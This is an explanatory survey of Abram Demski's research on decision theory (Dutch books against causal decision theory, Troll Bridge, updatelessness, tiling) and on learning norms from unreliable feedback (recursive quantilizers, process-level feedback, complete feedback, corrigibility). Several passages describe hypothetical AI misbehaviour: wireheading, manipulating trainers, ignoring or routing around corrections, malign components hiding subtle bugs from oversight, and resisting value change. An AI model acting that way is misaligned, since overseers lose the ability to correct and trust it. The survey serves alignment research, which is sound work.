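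Demski proposed treating the results of calculations like observations. The agent starts from a deliberately ignorant model in which a checker declares a set of sentences contradictory at random. The probability of this is 25% at the first step and halves at each later step, for a total of 50%. The agent picks one plan covering every possible sequence of results, treating impossible worlds the same way as possible ones, and sticks to it as it learns more. Demski had not written down the formulas, and acknowledged that Sandy's decision procedure was vague. Omega also had its own idea of what Sandy would do if offered a bet, and might have been forcing that idea on her. Demski thought a more general argument about consistency over time would answer both worries, and wished for a "logical Dutch book argument".

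### A bet against causal decision theory

Demski later found a Dutch book with a different target. He concludes from it that what an agent thinks it *would* get from an action should equal what it expects to get *given* that it takes the action. For this purpose, he counts any theory that relies on counterfactuals as causal, whether or not those counterfactuals concern physical causes.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is still deliberating and gives itself a 10% chance of taking only the big box. It then reasons causally that the big box has a 10% chance of being full.

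| Action | Counterfactual expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Take the big box only | $1 | $10 |
| Take both boxes | $2 | $1 |

A bookmaker can exploit the gap in the first row:

1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a ticket for 20 cents. If the agent takes only the big box, the ticket pays its winnings minus $1, so the agent would owe $1 if the box were empty. If it takes both boxes, the ticket is void.
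2. The agent is not yet choosing, so it bets by its conditional expectations. It sees a 10% chance of a $9 payout, values the ticket at 90 cents, and buys.
3. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 10 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it takes both boxes, the ticket is void. If it takes only the big box, it expects to win $1 on average, so the ticket is worth nothing. Whichever action it considers, selling looks better.
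4. The agent has lost 10 cents.

This bookmaker uses only the agent's probability and its two expectations, so it doesn't need to know more than the agent does. The agent also doesn't observe anything between buying the bet and selling it. Even if it did, it would have had no reason to buy, because it sells the bet back no matter what it chooses.

A far-sighted agent might see the sale coming and refuse the ticket. An earlier version, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), closes this loophole by reversing the order. Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in town or run, and waits in the predicted place. A causal agent takes each option with a probability of 50% and thinks each gives it an even chance of survival. As it acts, it can pay 1 unit for a side bet that returns 3 if it lives, for an expected profit of half a unit. Immediately afterwards, the bookmaker offers it half a unit in return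 for 3 if it lives. The agent now takes its action as evidence of where Death is, expects to die, and accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, leaving it half a unit down. Foresight does not help, because the second offer comes whether or not the agent takes the first bet, so the first bet still looks profitable.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also describes a scenario in which an agent following causal decision theory makes a single choice that loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book over time.

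### Does the bet survive without its assumptions?

The argument works only if the agent gives the action some probability. If our agent is certain that it will take both boxes, the ticket is worthless to it and the bookmaker can't sell it. The result then covers only the action the agent actually takes, which a causal theorist can accept. The possible loss also shrinks with the probability. At 10% the agent would pay up to 90 cents for the ticket, at 1% about 10 cents, and at 0.1% about 1 cent. Demski accepts that under the standards of logical induction, which allow small losses, an agent could keep a large gap for actions it hardly ever takes.

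The source of the probability also matters. One commenter supposed that the agent always intends to take both boxes, but that a built-in randomiser makes it take only the big box one time in ten. Selling the ticket along with its intended action is then sensible, since the ticket is void if the agent takes both boxes. If the sale does not go through when the randomiser acts, the agent loses 10 cents nine times in ten and gains $8.80 the tenth time. Demski replied that causal decision theory is meant for all agents, including those with random habits, and that it still recommends selling whichever action they take. This reply will not persuade anyone who judges a theory only by the agents that follow it. The bet is a stronger argument when the agent is uncertain because it hasn't finished thinking, which Demski argues is the normal condition of real agents.

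A second assumption is that the bets leave the choice unchanged. A commenter called Diffractor tested this with an agent choosing between two paths. The left path is worth 0 and the right path −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray costs 1,000. The agent would go right only if a ray had scrambled its circuits, so its conditional expectation for going right is −1,010, though its counterfactual expectation is still about −10. A bet big enough to tempt it onto the right path would make going right a sensible choice, so going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski answered with bets of about a millionth of a unit, too small to tempt the agent, but admitted that shrinking the bets may not work in every case. It cannot work where two actions are exactly tied. Another reader pointed out that buying the ticket might itself alter what the agent later does. Demski replied that Dutch books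 always treat bets as independent of everything else, but conceded that actions under our own control may need different laws of probability.

The bet works against an undecided agent if the stakes are too small to sway its choice. That covers many realistic cases, but it doesn't show that every gap between the two expectations is irrational.

### Equal, but calculated separately

Demski resists dropping counterfactuals and using evidential decision theory, though that would be simplest if the two expectations should be equal. He resists because of a problem called Troll Bridge, which Eisenstat had put forward as an argument for counterfactuals. An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge and none for staying put. If the agent crosses because its logic is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10.

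The agent evaluates actions by conditional expectation and follows the chicken rule. Suppose it could prove that crossing leads to −10. It would then cross only if the chicken rule forced it to, which means it had also proved it would not cross. Its logic would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So the claim is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem applies again. However confident the agent was in its logic beforehand, it proves that crossing leads to −10 and does not cross, even though it could have just crossed.

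An agent that keeps its counterfactual expectations separate from its conditional expectations can avoid this problem. Even if we suppose it has proved that crossing is bad, it may still think that it *would* get 10 points by crossing. It would then cross for a good reason, the troll would leave it alone, and the proof would fail. Without that proof, its conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10, so the two expectations agree in reality and differ only under the supposition that the proof exists.

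*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore treats counterfactuals as subjective but constrained, as Demski also did in a debate with Chris Leong. Demski models this on probability theory, which became possible when people stopped looking for the objectively correct belief in each situation and asked only which combinations of beliefs are coherent. Demski's minimal rule for counterfactuals is that if you believe A would follow from B, and B happens, then A must happen too.

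That rule is too weak for an agent to learn from experience in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent takes only the big box and finds $10. It may conclude that taking both would have given it $11. Nothing will refute this, since it didn't take both, and traders in a logical induction market who bet that the answer was $1 probably lose their money for good. An ordinary conditional bet would be better, because the traders get a refund when the condition fails. But its price has to respond to proofs, and that brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski suggested either adding axioms or inventing a new kind of conditional bet that proofs do not affect, but he had not worked out either one.

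The post also leaves open what such an agent could be guaranteed to learn, whether it would keep its own design, and whether the claim about Newcomb's problem is correct. Demski calls these questions "shovel-ready" and the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled". In the comments, he wished he had used more modest wording, since everything depended on the mathematics working out.

### Do we need impossible worlds at all?

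Jessica Taylor, another researcher who worked on these questions at MIRI, thinks the whole search is misguided, since nobody can reason very far about a contradictory world before running into the contradiction. Taylor offers two replacements. In the first, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. While the agent is still uncertain about its action, it can reason about what follows from each possibility, but the question no longer arises once it has acted. One drawback is that two agents who know different things can't easily agree on whether a decision was good.

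Taylor came to prefer the second replacement, policy-dependent source code. A robot that reads its own program and then goes left should imagine going right as the result of a different program, which its programmers would have written for some different reason. This changes the past, but it avoids the contradiction of the same program going right.

Demski objected that such an agent might fail to learn simple things. For example, it might repeatedly choose between left, which pays $10, and right, which pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to consider a world that would produce a program that goes right despite all this experience. Such worlds may be strange, and some may contain enormous rewards. If one in ten of them looks wonderful, the agent might keep going right about a tenth of the time, in case it is in one of them. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect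 optimiser choosing the worse option than to imagine that the agent is not a perfect optimiser. Demski came to find the idea more plausible, but still expected the learning problem to defeat it. Demski admits that the objection is a sketch, but Taylor's proposal had no decision procedure against which to check it.

A more basic challenge came from a developer of infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which agents work with sets of probability distributions and seek results that hold up across a whole set. The developer asked for a case where such an agent would do badly because it failed to respect logic. Demski had no such case and did not claim that the agent would do badly. A good learning algorithm might discard every hypothesis that fails Troll Bridge, but watching it do so would not explain what correct reasoning is. The developer also asked why exploitation by imaginary traders matters if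 nobody in the agent's environment can make those trades. Demski agreed that this was a weakness, but defended Dutch books because they tend to imply properties that are attractive for other reasons.

### Would the agent keep its own design?

The 2015 test is whether an agent would rewrite itself, and it doesn't require a bookmaker. A causal reasoner who expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow would want to become someone who takes only the big box, provided the predictor has not yet examined them. An agent that follows causal decision theory would therefore want to replace it with a different theory. Demski's work on tiling generalizes this test.

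*Seeking Collaborators* (2024) gives four reasons for working on tiling. An AI system should want to keep its safety features. People need to know when they can justifiably trust an AI. An AI should be content to leave human decisions alone, including decisions to modify it. And a decision theory that advises agents to abandon it is inconsistent. Earlier researchers had studied agents that must *prove* their successors safe, but Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Demski lost interest in that approach because agents that reason with probabilities seem to avoid the obstacle. Demski knew of no one else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so.

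The main candidate is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying only loses you $10, so both causal and evidential agents refuse. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10).

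Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, picks the best response to each observation separately. This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets which, is told that it is now on its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 if both presses are green and $5 if both are red. If it is 80% sure that it pressed red on the first turn, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing a whole policy at once.

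In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch proofs that, under certain conditions, neither version strictly prefers to modify itself. For UDT 1.1, it is enough that the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend only on outward behaviour. A robot that rewires itself then does no better than one that pretends to and then behaves the same way. But this result is of little help in understanding trust, because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, while a realistic agent has to trust its later self without knowing exactly what that self will do.

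The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent always has an action that modifies nothing and is at least as good as rewriting its response to some other situation. By a stricter fairness assumption, rewriting that response is worth the same as only pretending to rewrite it while already having the new response. That is worth no more than having the best response there. The agent knows that its actual response will be whatever UDT 1.0 picks, and the proof assumes that it trusts this pick to be as good as the best. The proof also assumes that each modification changes only one response and cannot set off other modifications, and that the agent does not expect coordination failures like the one with the buttons.

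Demski and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their result. The assumption about trusting the pick, which they call Faith in Joint Argmax, is like assuming you know how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also do not address agents that lack the time to work out their own beliefs. The conclusion is fairly weak, because an agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent to doing so. The theorems use conditional expectations throughout, so they do not test Demski's 2021 hope that well-constrained counterfactuals would tile better than permissive ones.

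Two later papers relax the assumptions. *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes Demski's follow-up, "Communication & Trust", as an incremental improvement. The first paper had a special class of self-modifying actions that always work. "Communication & Trust" instead has the agent believe that every action has some chance of disrupting its thinking. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent's faith in its own choices fall short by an amount that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns.

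### What should an updateless agent start from?

A UDT agent uses its initial beliefs to judge every policy, and if it has limited time to think, those beliefs may be as arbitrary as a logical inductor's early prices. The 2015 post had already described this problem, noting that an agent becomes an unreliable partner if it keeps revising its calculations but is stuck with its first guesses if it stops too early.

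*Understanding Trust* uses a variant of counterfactual mugging to show what a solution should look like. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega asks only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. A good updateless agent would learn from evidence unless it had a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want the same to be true of what an agent learns by thinking, but they offer only conjectures about how to achieve this. LessWrong's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes a compromise in which some of the agent's initial probabilities may change without a full update on the evidence.

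Some of Demski's friends still doubt that UDT answers the right question. They think UDT identifies the best policy to have, while the other theories identify the best act once you are in a situation, so the theories don't conflict. *Coherent Care* (2026) argues against this view. Demski defines a decision problem as something we can put any decision procedure into and see what happens, and asks that the beliefs the problem gives the agent match the actual frequencies.

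The traditional Smoking Lesion problem fails this requirement for causal agents. In it, a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so smokers get cancer more often although smoking is harmless. But causal agents would all smoke whether or not they had the gene, so among them smoking would not be correlated with cancer. Problems with predictors meet the requirement. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the big one only if you would leave the small one on seeing the big one full. We can test any decision procedure on this problem, and those that leave the small box end up richer.

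By this standard UDT does best on any given problem, but someone has to supply its starting beliefs, whereas causal and evidential agents need only their current ones. Demski calls this "a real cost", especially where humans and an AI do not share the same concepts. *Coherent Care* also describes a second way of matching beliefs to frequencies, which favours agents that update. Demski prefers the first way because it seems more general, but could imagine switching to the second. The truce therefore looks weaker than before, but it has not collapsed. According to MATS, Demski's research plan for 2026 sets updatelessness aside for now. Demski plans to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to study when the first should trust the second.

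## How can a machine learn norms when no feedback is fully reliable?

An AI needs a standard of good behaviour to behave well, but people cannot write that standard down completely or teach it without mistakes. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski proposed that alignment research should aim for a machine that could learn it anyway. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should".

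Value learning, the more usual target, assumes that people have certain values, which the machine tries to infer from what they say and do. Demski thinks norms result from complicated negotiations between people, so they may not maximise any set of values. Queueing for a bus, for example, may be nobody's favourite way to board. Imitating people isn't enough either, because people often break their own norms.

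Demski's main example is language. Suppose one writer in five misspells "definitely". A program trained only to imitate these writers will misspell it about one time in five, while a learner that has grasped the norm will always spell it correctly. Even the bad spellers will agree with the learner once they check a dictionary. We could also recognise better-than-human writing by its clearer arguments, wider and more accurate knowledge, or how exciting it was to read. People can teach a learner to use language better than they do because they are better at recognising good usage than at producing it.

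Children learn to speak even though nobody can fully define correct usage. Native speakers follow rules they can't state, and linguists have spent years trying to state them. Common usage, speakers' judgements and textbook rules are all good evidence, but any of them can be wrong.

Demski accepts that a Bayesian with the right prior could learn norms by updating on all this evidence. But a prior learned from people would include habits of thought that they don't endorse. Demski says that copying people would get us "99% of the way" and leaves open whether that would be safe enough, but wants a theory that covers the rest.

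### Feedback that may be wrong

The agenda has three main requirements, each with two sub-requirements. Demski was later dissatisfied with how he had explained their importance, so he wrote *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) to explain the purpose of each.

"No perfect feedback" means that the system must be able to learn even though any piece of data may be corrupt. Otherwise it could never recover from a teacher's mistake. "Uncertain feedback" lets teachers express doubt, for example by labeling a picture as 90% likely to show a cat. They might also use virtual evidence to say how strongly they lean toward a label without choosing a final probability.

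Neither method helps with a teacher who is confident but systematically wrong, so Demski also asks for "reinterpretable feedback". The system should be able to work out that someone's judgements get worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad. If it decides that the distinction between fruit and vegetables is useless, it should still keep what it learned from labels that relied on that distinction.

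John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested building this ability in. The system would treat feedback as a message from someone trying to tell it something, as players treat hints in the word game Codenames. A player who hints "blue" could mean "sky" and "sapphire" or "sky" and "water", but they would probably have hinted "weather" for the second pair, so they probably mean the first. Demski thought any such system needed this idea, but worried that building it in would permanently tie the system to one model of communication. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory of how an AI could move beyond its initial model.

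### Who judges the judges?

Machine learning usually works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the system is doing. Demski assumes there is "no perfect loss function", meaning that people will never write down a loss they would be happy to see fully optimised. A strong optimiser tends to find ways to get a low loss without achieving the real goal, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

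The machine could instead learn what people value, but someone would still have to specify how it should learn. A mistake in that specification might encourage it to manipulate people or to seize control of its own reward signal, which is called wireheading. In *The Pointers Problem* (2021), Demski also cites Stuart Armstrong's result on why it is hard to infer values from behaviour. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and doing it badly, or trying to lose and doing it well. Both explanations fit their moves, and Armstrong found that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem.

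The machine could learn how to learn values, but someone would then have to specify how it does that. Having the machine learn this too seems to help, but it leaves a similar problem one level higher, and so on without end. If the designers stop at some level, a mistake there could become permanent, which "learning at all levels" is meant to prevent. But people can give feedback on only a few levels, and a system that is very unsure how to learn can't learn much. "Between-level sharing" addresses this by letting the system apply a lesson from one level to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is a good starting rule at almost every level, and a warning against manipulating people is useful at all of them.

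Demski therefore answers the regress by combining all the levels in one learner, which applies what it learns about judging to its own judgements. A commenter suggested aiming for a mechanism that we can't expect to improve on. Demski agreed and wanted the design to guarantee this. If we could say what a better mechanism would do, we could tell the system, and it would take that into account.

### Correcting how a system thinks

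The third main requirement is "process-level feedback", which lets people criticise how the system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever its supervisor presses a button. It might conclude that it is rewarded for doing its job, or for the button going down. The second hypothesis predicts the rewards slightly better, because the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, so further rewards will never be evidence against it. Someone who could inspect the robot's reasoning could tell it that this is the wrong way to think about reward.

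The easiest way to add such feedback is to have a separate part of the system supervise the rest, but then nobody can correct the supervising part, which may be just as dangerous. Demski therefore asks for "whole-process feedback", which can reach every part of the system that can adapt.

People also can't inspect every hypothesis, so the system needs "learned generalization" from the examples they do judge. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't provide this. Suppose two hypotheses based on the same dangerous idea have a probability of 20% each, and harmless ones share the other 60%. If someone rejects one of the dangerous hypotheses, a Bayesian rescales the rest to add up to 100%. This raises the other dangerous hypothesis from 20% to 25%, when it should have become more suspect.

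One reader thought a couple of people could solve this problem by working part-time for a few years. They imagined a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies the system, occasionally including the component itself. Demski explained why the problem was awkward, without claiming it would take longer. Hypotheses would have to evaluate one another and themselves, so confidence in a hypothesis could depend on itself. A new observation would change the hypotheses' probabilities directly, and then again as their evaluations of one another changed, which seems to violate Bayes' rule. Each requirement might be easy to meet alone, but the easy solutions might not work together.

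Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which is stating the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting the system to pursue it. Process-level feedback could help with both, but Demski calls it only a preliminary step towards inner alignment. People would need much better tools for reading a system's reasoning. The system would also have to start out benign, or it might interpret their criticism in a harmful way. Finally, the system might have to run a dangerous hypothesis to evaluate it.

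### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketched a formal model to show that the requirements were not simply impossible. It uses quantilizers, which optimise only mildly. Suppose a machine has 10,000 equally likely plans, one of them disastrous, and its scoring is so flawed that the disaster comes out on top. A machine that takes the best-scoring plan will choose the disaster. A quantilizer set to 10% picks at random from the top 1,000 plans, so the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. In general, if a disaster has probability *c* in the trusted distribution of actions and the quantilizer samples from the top fraction *q*, then

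risk ≤ c / q = (1/10,000) / (1/10) = 1/1,000

This bound holds however bad the scores are, but someone still has to supply the scores, the trusted distribution and the fraction. In the recursive version, quantilizers choose these as well. Each candidate is a package containing an answer to the user's problem, a scoring rule, a trusted distribution and a fraction. The system draws three packages, takes the scoring rule from one, the trusted distribution from another and the fraction from the third, and uses them to select a new package. It repeats this until the distribution of packages stops changing. People can give feedback on an answer, on a scoring rule or on how to judge scoring rules, and the system treats all of it as evidence about which packages it should have started with.

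Demski judged that the model did well on imperfect loss functions and on learning at all levels, but badly on reinterpreting feedback. People had to translate each piece of feedback into an update, and the translation stayed fixed whatever the system learned later. Malign packages in the first round could also select harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, so later feedback would miss them.

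*Recursive Quantilizers II*, published that December, describes a design in which people shape the first round directly. In the idealised version, all the feedback is available from the beginning. The system takes it literally in the first round and may interpret it more cleverly in later ones, so it can look for what people meant but cannot shut out their feedback. The practical version lacks this guarantee because people would keep adding feedback during training. Demski warns that a partly trained system could easily ignore their feedback on important matters where it was sure they were mistaken. The design resembles iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for a series of AI systems in which a person answers hard questions with the help of one system and the next learns to imitate the result, but Demski wanted a system that could also improve on how humans reason.

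Repetition, however, undermines the safety bound. If each round adds a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, the bound reaches 100% after 1,000 rounds. If the risk instead halved every round, the total would stay below 1 in 500. Demski suggested requiring such a reduction, but the system itself would have to estimate the risk, and one bad estimate could ruin every later round.

Finding a trustworthy distribution is also hard. There should be many possible systems with coherent but wrong values. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 of the distribution, and finding a good system means selecting the top millionth. Then the bound, *c*/*q*, is 1,000, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Demski considered sampling only slight variations on a system that people already trusted, but even a slight variation might prefer to change its values later. He began to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong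 starting point. They also rebuild their picture of good reasoning at every step, and nothing prevents a Dutch book across the steps.

### Objections to the agenda

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for the Alignment Newsletter, asked why a system should handle levels of feedback that people could never give, instead of stopping at the fifth level, say, if people can't manage a sixth. Demski wanted the system to work out what people would have said if they had better working memories. Shah also pointed out that a simple training method can produce a system that interprets people more carefully than the method itself does. He preferred to notice failures and fix them as they arose. For example, an AI could fall back on a safe routine outside approved situations, and people could approve more situations over time. Demski feared that a system slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong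 values, could cause lasting harm through subtle influence.

Shah's point about training weakens the case for a special mechanism to handle every level. It weakens the case for process-level feedback less, because Shah granted that a network might fail to learn the intended concept, and process-level feedback is meant to catch that failure.

In June 2021, Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the agenda as part of a peer-review experiment on the Alignment Forum. They found it thought-provoking but doubted that language has a single standard of correct use. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and norms about suspending disbelief vary with the genre and the reader. A system could write better than people in many genres without approaching any one ideal. Shimi had already suggested, in a comment on the original post, that rules fit language badly because language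 keeps changing. Demski answered that even if English stopped changing today, nobody could state all its rules. But he accepted that endless reflection on correct usage would amount to changing the language. The reviewers' objection does little to weaken the agenda, since a system that had to learn many norms would still need to cope with unreliable teachers.

The reviewers' doubts about the regress are more serious. They asked what would give feedback on how to apply a preference for simplicity if that preference applies at every level. A learner that judges itself depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such learners might reach different conclusions about the same norms. Demski already concedes much of this by requiring that the system start out benign. The reviewers did not expect the agenda to solve the problem, because its purpose was to describe open questions. They also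 noted that the original post had not shown why its requirements were critical to safety, but acknowledged that Demski had since given further arguments.

### Values that change like beliefs

Each package in a recursive quantilizer still has a scoring function. Earlier in 2020, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski had argued that a rational agent doesn't need a function that assigns a value to every possible world. Such a function takes a complete physical description of the universe as input, so if the agent cares about beauty, the function has to identify it from a description of quarks.

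Demski prefers a framework by Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns values directly to events it can think about. To be consistent, the value of an event must equal the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. If a picnic is worth 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and the chance of sun is 70%, the picnic is worth 7, and a new forecast would change that value.

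This allows preferences that no program could calculate from a complete history of the world. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a certain button and loses 10 if it never does. A program checking the history day by day can't give the score until it finds a press, so if there isn't one it will search forever. The agent can instead use probabilities to calculate an expected score. Say it assigns a 50% chance to never pressing, 25% to pressing on the first day, 12.5% to the second, and so on. Its expected score is 0 at the start. After a day without a press, the chance that it ever presses falls to one third and the expected score to −3.3. After two days, they are 20% and −6. Such an agent would press the button immediately.

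In a review, a developer of infra-Bayesianism agreed that it was a mistake to define values on physical descriptions, but thought Demski had only hinted at an alternative. In the post, Demski did not specify what language the events are stated in or how observations should change their values. The reviewer also described a case where a randomly chosen program runs and the button gets pressed if and when the program halts. A computer can simulate this day by day, but no computer can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed. Values assigned to events are therefore not always computable.

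Demski's preferred version relies on logical induction, which requires only that traders cannot exploit the agent's expectations. But he acknowledged that such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it would press it one day. This behavior would be coherent, but the agent's designers might strongly object to it. Demski ended by asking how they could give the agent feedback to prevent the mistake.

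### What a symbol is about

People's values concern things in their own picture of the world, and an AI may picture the world differently. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which took its name from Demski's posts, is about what those things correspond to in reality. A parent's wish for their child to be safe isn't fulfilled by merely believing that the child is safe. Sometimes nothing in reality corresponds to what a person values. In his own post on the problem, Demski gave the example of someone who wants to please ghosts. He argued that researchers should not impose a general rule for such cases, because the right response depends on what the person would want. The machine therefore also has to learn how to translate between the two pictures from unreliable feedback.

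The sequence *Pointing at Normativity* collects Demski's later posts on these questions. In "Teleosemantics!" (2023) he adopted the theory that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. A map is about a town because someone adjusted the map to fit the town, rather than the reverse. On this theory, a teacher's label can be about correct usage even when it is wrong, as long as the teacher was trying to reflect correct usage. Later that year, Demski connected meaning with agency in "Meaning & Agency".

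Philosophers object to theories of this kind with the case of a swampman, a fully formed human who assembles by chance in a swamp. Evolution did not shape the swampman's thoughts, so they would seem to mean nothing. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski defends a version of the theory in which they do have meaning, because we can best explain them as aiming to fit the world, just as we explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win.

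### Complete feedback

Demski returned to logical induction in "Complete Feedback" (2024), which proposes a weak form of corrigibility, or openness to correction. A trainer can add any trader to the system's market. Since one trader can cancel another's trades, the trainer can oppose any pattern of reasoning in the system. A trainer who controls only rewards cannot do this, and can never rule out the hypothesis that whatever gets rewarded is good.

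As in the later *Legitimate Deliberation*, the system may act now on feedback it expects to receive, but it must not trust feedback it would get illegitimately, by manipulating the trainer. A trainer who plans to make the system stand still tomorrow but doesn't want it to stop today can plan to say when the instruction takes effect. Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety but far from sufficient. He does not yet know what such a system could be guaranteed to learn. It is also unclear how to discourage the system from manipulating people without encouraging it to rewrite itself to ignore feedback it considers illegitimate.

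One commenter warned against inserting beliefs that the rest of the training pushes against. If trainers gave an AI false beliefs about bioweapons while also training it to predict accurately, it might find a way around their intervention. The commenter did not object to using feedback to choose among self-fulfilling predictions. If an AI stands up or stays seated depending on which it expects to do, either prediction would be correct, so feedback can favor one without reducing accuracy. Another reader asked for the mathematics, and Demski agreed that the idea deserved a better write-up.

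Nobody seems to have built or tested a recursive quantilizer, or any other system designed to meet Demski's full list. Researchers have made more progress on getting systems to accept correction at all. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected all updates, which removes the system's reason to avoid updates. In simple navigation puzzles and in tests with language models writing code, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. There is still no working method for learning from corrections that may themselves be mistaken, which Demski also wants.
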